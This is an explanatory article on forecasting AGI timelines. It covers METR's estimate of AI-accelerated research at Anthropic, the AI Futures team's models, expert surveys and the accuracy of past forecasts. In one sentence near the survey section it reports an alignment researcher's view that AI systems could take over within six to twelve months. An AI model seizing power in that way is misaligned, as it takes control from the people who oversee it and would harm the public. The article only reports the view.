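| Uplift today is 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model | 5 | September 2028 |

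The choice of target affects the date least, which is an advantage over time horizons. Today's uplift affects it most, and is hard to measure even inside a company. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output if each line of code was as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

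The team's third method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one number. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI score. The team extends that curve and guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing capacity a company uses to serve customers. Revenue growth also isn't steady. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

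All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the team concedes that it may have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views. The forecasters also differed in August, when the median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. They gave a 90% chance of it arriving by 2030, 2050 and 2070 respectively. Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages, because the model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms.

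### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

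The published figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

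Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, could explain the scores of the public models. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out that explanation.

METR's view of the cause is more tentative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says, Anthropic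 redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up.

If AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. If better algorithms supply between half and two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps to its old pace, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, then

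speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, effective labour has to rise 4 to 9 times, the square of the speed-up. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12. Using the square is a strong assumption, though. If labour counted for two-thirds of the result instead of half, the same speed-up would take only about 3 to 5 times as much labour, before any allowance for harder discoveries.

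In Kokotajlo's August calculation, an uplift of 10 would leave only 1.1 doublings, or about five months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in April 2027 instead of May 2028.

### The November forecast and its critics

Five days after METR published its estimate, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts. They took METR's figures to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, which put it five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo had the most aggressive forecast, but even his model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026. In August he had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now every forecaster on the team thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

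They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rate at which each ECI point adds more uplift | July or December 2027 |
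| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Only the last of the five methods accounts for automation speeding up progress further, which partly explains its early date. But that method selects simulations to which its model had assigned a low probability. The team accepts that the model was wrong but has not settled on a reason, so a corrected model might produce a different date from the same evidence. Most of the methods also depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than five independent results would be.

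Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He points out that with exponential growth, a small change in the rate can move the date a long way. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, endorsed METR's findings but later became more doubtful about what people were inferring from them. His main objection concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats that step as more AI research, so anything that speeds up AI research brings TED-AI closer. People with longer timelines dispute this, because AI may need data from other fields that an automated researcher can't produce alone. METR studied AI research at one company, so its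 findings can't settle the matter. Mowshowitz disagrees with Tadepalli and expects that a Superhuman AI Researcher would soon build something like TED-AI, but this restates the assumption that Tadepalli questions.

Tadepalli also objects that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but compute for experiments is still a likely cause. If Anthropic's researchers were getting more done because they could run more experiments, AI's share would be below 80%, and the feedback from AI to further progress would be weaker than the forecasters assume.

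The economist's version of this worry is that extra labour achieves little without extra compute. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks a twofold speed-up from labour refutes the strongest forms of this view, though a shortage of compute could still slow progress later. He therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. His argument depends on labour having caused the speed-up, which Tadepalli doubts. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is also redacted.

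### Where perception and physical work come in

All of these forecasts start from measurements of work on computers:

| Input | What it measures | Perception | Physical action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Little | None |
| Coding uplift | How much faster engineers write code | Little | None |
| Revenue | What customers pay for AI | Some, where they use it to interpret images or sound | Almost none |
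| Capabilities index | Scores on tests, mostly with clear answers | Depends on the test | None |

This limitation is small for forecasts of an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher, because the work being forecast resembles the work being measured. Forecasting TED-AI means extrapolating further, from AI research to every other white-collar job, including those that depend on inspecting photographs, scans or drawings. The missing data that Tadepalli has in mind could include examples of such work.

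The AI Futures team's wording of the TED-AI definition varies. In August the team wrote "virtually all cognitive tasks", but in the November update it wrote "virtually all tasks" in one place and referred to white-collar work in another. Taken literally, "virtually all tasks" would include physical work, but the team's dates cover only the abilities needed for desk work.

METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a physical task had a horizon a thousand times shorter than software tasks, it would be ten doublings behind, or three and a half years at 129 days per doubling and almost five and a half at 196.5. But this assumes that physical skill grows as fast as software skill, and the software measurements provide no evidence of that. A software agent can run its code and see within seconds whether it works, while a robot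 learning to load a dishwasher has to practice with real plates unless its developers have a good enough simulation.

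## What do surveys predict, and how much later do they put physical work?

The forecasts in the previous section come from a small group of people who rely heavily on data from one company. Surveys collect the views of hundreds or thousands of researchers, most of whom give each question far less thought. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may have no special skill at forecasting. But one questionnaire can include questions about both wiring a house and proving a theorem, so surveys are a good way to find out how much later researchers expect AI to do physical work.

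### Asking AI researchers

In 1972 Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at adult human level. His poll, published a year later, was one of the first on the question. Hardly anyone chose ten years or less. Most answers were spread across 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Each person picked a single interval, so the poll shows how much they disagreed but not how unsure each of them was.

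Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked each person for the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answer was around 2040–2050 for a 50% chance and 2075 for 90%. Their HLMI only has to be able to do most professions, so it should arrive earlier than a machine that can do everything. The sample of 170 people may also have leaned towards early dates, because the largest group had attended conferences on AGI, which attract few people who think AGI is centuries away.

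Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, asking nearly the same questions each time. In October 2023 it approached researchers who had published at any of six such venues, and about 15% replied, according to its *FAQ*. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that half the respondents named years for set probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for set years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI). The team fitted gamma distributions, which have a long tail of late dates, to the answers and averaged the curves, giving the two question formats equal weight.

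The averaged forecast gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the chance reaches 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Late 2130s | Over 70 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

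The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between the first and second surveys, and thirteen years earlier between the second and third. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the second and third surveys.

Forecasts depend heavily on the format of the question. In 2023, researchers who named years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The 2022 survey had the same 17-year gap, with 29 years in one format and 46 in the other, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. The two formats ask logically the same question, and nobody knows which is more accurate. The headline date of 2047 combines the answers to both.

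The method of combining the answers matters too. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, the median respondent put a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) 100 years away. Averaging the curves fitted to each respondent's answers in the same survey gave about 120 years. When AI Impacts reanalyzed the 2023 data, it found that the choice of curve hardly affected the result, but replacing the average with the median affected it a lot. AI Impacts has very low confidence that the median is the better choice. It is much more confident that anyone reporting these surveys should show the whole range of answers, since individual researchers' curves cover almost every combination of date and probability.

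Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even so, 44% of the people asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date, which suggests that many of them didn't know how wide the disagreement was.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Those answers are also two years old, and predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

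### Panels, markets and company heads

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys the same people repeatedly, so changes in the results are less likely to come from changes in who answered. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events.

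The panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. It does not have to be able to do any physical tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median year as 2050. That date is conditional. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median was 80%. They then gave a date on the assumption that this would happen. The conditional forecast puts a 25% chance on AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough forecast without the condition:

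- By 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- By 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- By 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The unconditional 50% point is therefore around 2057, seven years later than the figure people are likely to quote. This is approximate because medians from two separate questions don't strictly multiply. Superforecasters gave the same 80% probability and a conditional median of 2047.

The panel's questions are often about what panellists will agree on, and the answers are easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the project, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the question had been about choosing which of three described scenarios best matched events. Someone can choose the rapid scenario as the closest match without believing that everything in it will happen. The organisers corrected the summary.

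In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts, across all questions, comes from disagreement between experts. The rest, also about half, comes from the uncertainty each expert expresses in his or her own forecasts.

The panel also expects slower progress than the trends in the previous section suggest. Its median expert expects an AI system to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster expects this by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. In October 2026, the leading 80% horizon was between three and four hours, so it has to double a little more than once to reach eight. If it doubles as fast as METR's 50% horizon has, it will reach eight hours in the first half of 2027.

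Heads of AI companies have given earlier dates than most of the panel. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He describes it as a system that has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in July 2025 that there was about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. He defines AGI by human cognitive abilities. Todd (2026) judges in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that company leaders' recent forecasts were only slightly too early, while those of experts and superforecasters were too late.

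Prediction markets fall between the company heads and the large surveys. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that the markets' central estimates were in the 2030s. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the dates that 15 people and organisations, including Amodei, Hassabis and the forecasting site Metaculus, had published by April 2026, on a scale from 2026 to 2046. All the dates are for cognitive labour, so the chart doesn't show when any of them expects machines to do physical work.

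Some forecasters have moved their dates again since then. Mowshowitz reports in a November 2026 round-up that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. The LEAP wave closed six months before METR published the findings that prompted these changes.

### Desk tasks and physical tasks

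The dates forecasters set for particular tasks show most directly how much weight they give to the body. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. It counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to try. The table combines some of those results with dates from the 2016 survey.

| Task or occupation | Mainly physical? | Survey | 50% chance by |
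|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school essay | No | 2016 | 2026 |
| Drive a truck | Yes | 2016 | 2027 |
| Write a bestselling book | No | 2016 | 2049 |
| Work as a surgeon | Yes | 2016 | 2053 |
| Fold laundry | Yes | 2023 | 2033 or earlier |
| Wire a new house | Yes | 2023 | 2040 |
| Write a high-quality machine-learning paper | No | 2023 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | No | 2023 | 2045 |

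In surveys, the forecast dates for physical tasks fall among those for desk tasks rather than after them. Only six of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey had dates more than ten years away, and only one of those, wiring a house, was physical. Respondents put solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, furthest away, at 27 years, but AI did it in three. In 2016, respondents expected machines to replace surgeons decades before replacing AI researchers.

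This is evidence that researchers in 2016 and 2023 did not see the physical world as the main obstacle. It is weaker evidence that they were right, partly because the lists contain few physical tasks. None is like nursing a confused patient or repairing an old boiler in a cramped cupboard, where a worker must cope with surroundings that nobody has prepared. Folding laundry in a laboratory is easier than most physical jobs.

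Metaculus also runs two long-standing questions on AGI. The first, on "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass a form of the Turing test, answer questions that depend on common sense, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The second adds a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from its parts. Through 2025, the site's forecasters put the second several years after the first. The robot can explain only part of that gap, because the second question also requires a longer and more hostile Turing test, a programming test and a much broader exam. Building a model car is also a narrow test of manual skill, and a developer might pass it with a robot trained mostly for that purpose while still being far from a machine that could work as a mechanic.

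People's expectations for their own jobs suggest a larger role for physical work. In October 2026, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with Anthropic staff. 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current job by then.

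Physical work could explain some of that tenfold difference, since many US workers drive, cook, lift or clean, while most people at an AI company work at a computer. Experience with the tools could also explain some of it. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Comparing American office workers with American manual workers would separate the two explanations better than comparing either group with Anthropic staff.

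### Why the gap between tasks and occupations is so wide

The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL is probably not a good measure of how much later forecasters expect machines to do physical work. Grace and colleagues suggest physical manipulation as one explanation for the gap, but other results from the same surveys make it hard to believe that it explains most of it.

Just before answering the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The largest group of answers fell under computing and mathematics (91), followed by science (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and sport (39). Some of these jobs are physical, such as surgery, nursing and professional football, but construction, repair and cleaning, which are almost entirely physical, didn't make the top five.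 If respondents had seen dexterity and vision as the main obstacles to FAOL, they should have named jobs like plumbing, care work and roofing. They may have been flattering their own profession, but even so, computer scientists who named computer science were probably not thinking about robot hands when they answered the FAOL question.

The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys also suggests that robotics doesn't explain why forecasts for FAOL are later than those for HLMI. The big news of that year was about chatbots, so if robotics were the reason, the FAOL forecast should have moved less than the HLMI forecast. Instead, FAOL moved 48 years earlier and HLMI only 13. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, a cut of 37%, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, a cut of 35%. Researchers seem to have shortened both waits by about a third without thinking separately about how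 fast robots were improving. The 2023 survey also drew on more conferences, though Grace and colleagues found little sign that this changed the answers.

The questions also differ in a way unrelated to physical work, because only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Suppose a respondent sees a 0.5% chance each year of a war or collapse that would end AI research. Over 93 years that risk adds up to about 37%, enough to push a 50% date back a long way. Over 24 years it comes to 11%.

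Subtracting one survey's date from another's also doesn't isolate the effect of physical work. LEAP's AGI only has to do desk work, and only 90% of the tasks in each job. HLMI has to do every task, including the physical ones. HLMI is much harder as defined, yet the AI Impacts survey dates it to 2047, while LEAP's experts date their AGI to 2050, or about 2057 without the condition. LEAP also asked its question two and a half years later, when most published forecasts had moved earlier. The choice of panel and wording therefore affected the dates more than whether the machine had to do physical work.

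Question format shifted the answers by 17 years in both surveys. It can't have produced the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, since AI Impacts used both formats for both questions, but it shows how far answers can move when a question's meaning stays the same. In its reanalysis, AI Impacts recommends, with moderate confidence, merging the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. On that view, most of the gap reflects inconsistency in the answers.

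A fairer test would be to ask half of a panel LEAP's AGI question and the other half the same question without the word "non-physical". The difference between the two groups' dates would then come almost entirely from physical work. LEAP could run this test, but it has asked about robotics and AGI in separate waves.

The 2023 survey asked how halving each of several inputs would have affected AI progress. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the price of computing would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or improvements in algorithms would have reduced it the least. The differences were small, however, and Grace and colleagues take the result as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. They also suspect that some people misread the question, because so many answered 0% or 100%. The question about training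 datasets didn't distinguish between text copied from the internet and recordings that someone had to make with a camera or a robot.

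## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Until human-level AI exists, a dated forecast of it can be proved wrong only by being too early. A forecast of 1985 has already failed, but a forecast of 2047 could still prove too early or too late. So every forecast that has failed so far was too early, and that would be true even if most forecasters tended to predict dates that were too late. Sarma and colleagues list "no resolved forecasts" first among the reasons why nobody can tell which AGI forecasters to trust. People can, however, score predictions about earlier milestones once they fall due.

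### Scoring a forecast before its target arrives

A researcher who expects human-level AI in 2047 probably also has a date in mind for a machine that can write a school essay, and that date comes sooner. For yes-or-no milestones like this one, the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the probability p that the forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

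Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance gets a Brier score of 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster has to score lower than that to show any knowledge.

Levermore (2023), writing for AI Impacts, gave the median forecasts for narrow tasks in the 2016 survey of AI researchers a score of 0.21, where lower is better. By his reading, the researchers had expected nine of the milestones to have happened by early 2023, and ten had. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, so the dates were not much too early or too late overall. Forecasters on Metaculus have done about as well on questions about AI. According to *Exploring Metaculus’s AI Track Record*, the community scored 0.207,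 and the site's own combination of their answers scored 0.182.

A forecaster can have a decent average score and still be overconfident, so scorers also check calibration. About 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance should happen. Checking this takes dozens of questions, because a single surprise proves little. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see about one in 25 of her 4% events happen.

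Scenarios such as AI 2027 describe one path and don't attach a probability to each step. The natural measure of their accuracy is pace, which is actual progress divided by the progress predicted for the same period. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

### The early misses and the twenty-year habit

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

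Hans Moravec's forecast is more instructive because it was half right. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's processing power, which he then estimated at 10 trillion operations a second, before 2010. Moravec recounts that Virginia Tech passed that figure in 2004 by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, but human-level AI did not arrive with it. The self-navigating vehicles that the company Seegrid was building at the time ran on about a billion operations a second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy.

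Famous quotations are a poor sample of what the field believed. Luke Muehlhauser traced many early predictions to their sources for Open Philanthropy in 2016. He found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but later writers often exaggerate it. Donald Michie's 1972 poll supports this, since hardly anyone in it expected human-level AI within ten years.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed 257 predictions made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year by which the predictor saw a 50% chance if they gave one, and the median answer if the source was a survey. A survey of dozens of people therefore had the same weight as one journalist's prediction.

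The predictions clustered around twenty years ahead, with 34 of the 95 placing AI between 16 and 25 years in the future. The 15 that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The usual explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant but too far away for anyone to prove her wrong during her current career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

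Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that the predictions of experts and non-experts were indistinguishable, since 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts predicted that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away. That finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed that a miscommunication had caused the data he coded to be misinterpreted.

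Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by the predictor's field:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but people working on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose the near range. The correction is less widely known than the original, mistaken claim, which Sarma and colleagues repeated in 2026.

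The clustering survived in weaker form in every group except "everyone else". Using the same data, AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also found that people making predictions before and after 2000 expected similar waits. If forecasters had been converging on a real date, the waits should have shrunk. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so less than 2% of the time, so the earliest public predictors probably were unusually hopeful. They had also chosen to make their predictions publicly, and AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* reports that surveys produce medians about a decade later than such voluntary statements.

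The habit of predicting "twenty years" is a reason to doubt how people arrived at their dates, but it doesn't prove the dates wrong. For someone writing in 2012, 16 to 25 years ahead meant 2028 to 2037. Many forecasters now give dates in or before that range, and they have much better evidence.

### Forecasts that fell due in 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI test scores and other measures for the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers of 421 people with the results:

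| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

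These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They were close on the first two tests, too high on one and too low on the other two, and they predicted only slightly more than half the actual revenue. An earlier analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, posted on Open Philanthropy's website, found that forecasters underestimated test scores and, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic measures.

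The FrontierMath forecasts were accurate partly because of lucky timing. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and then OpenAI's o3 model reached 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that, among people who answered before o3, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024.

Other groups did worse. Todd's October 2026 review scored AI researchers, company heads, superforecasters, the general public and Todd himself, and superforecasters and the general public did worst. Company heads gave dates that were only slightly too early. Todd suggests correcting for this, since what they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen.

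Todd's own forecasts of benchmark scores were far too low. As a member of the LEAP panel in August 2025, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the leading model had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. Most panellists expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, which it did in April, while Todd predicted six hours. If the leading horizon was three to four hours in mid-October and doubles every 129 days, it will be between about four and a half and six hours at the end of the year, so his forecast may prove slightly high.

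He gives two reasons for being slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%, but when scores grow by a constant factor, it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%.

At first, revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's account it had passed $100 billion in July. His median forecast of $225 billion for all the frontier companies now looks too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

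Superforecasters' longer-range dates have also been moving earlier. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060 and a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP had a median of 2047. The real shift is smaller than thirteen years because the definitions differ and the 2047 median assumes that AGI arrives this century. The shift still suggests that the earlier forecast was wrong, since the passage of time alone should push a median later.

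### A famous mathematics problem, 28 years early

The largest forecasting error on record is in mathematics. According to Todd, AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

OpenAI published a solution to one of them on 8 September 2026. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, published that month, about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt.

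In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI, and Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved, with heavy AI assistance, that fluids can reach infinite speeds without any outside force. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central open question in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. P versus NP and several other Millennium Prize problems were still open in late November.

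A median of 2054 does not rule out success in 2026. If the respondents had thought success equally likely in each year, their median would imply a chance of about 4% by September 2026. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. A survey with dozens of tasks should produce an occasional surprise of that size, but this one is harder to attribute to bad luck because researchers in the 2023 survey expected this task to take the longest.

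Armstrong and Sotala had warned that people can predict "grind", meaning work that needs only effort and money, but not insight. Their example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could date, though they thought the problem's age hinted that a proof probably wasn't close. Todd similarly assumed there would be a gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. If there was such a gap, AI crossed it within months. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted this, in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

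### AI 2027, first too fast and then too slow

The AI 2027 scenario included enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July raised that to 75%, and Todd put it at 70–90% in October. The scenario described its authors' single most likely path, and their median dates were later, so they should have expected progress to fall somewhat behind it.

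Individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which curve counts as the forecast, because the team's first published graph contained an error. The average also depends on the method used. The mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gave 58–66%.

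At 65% of the scenario's pace, its 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029 in February, and by August he had moved it to November 2027.

Then the forecasts erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating the speed-up. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's findings. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their AI Futures Model had given that speed-up a chance of less than 4%.

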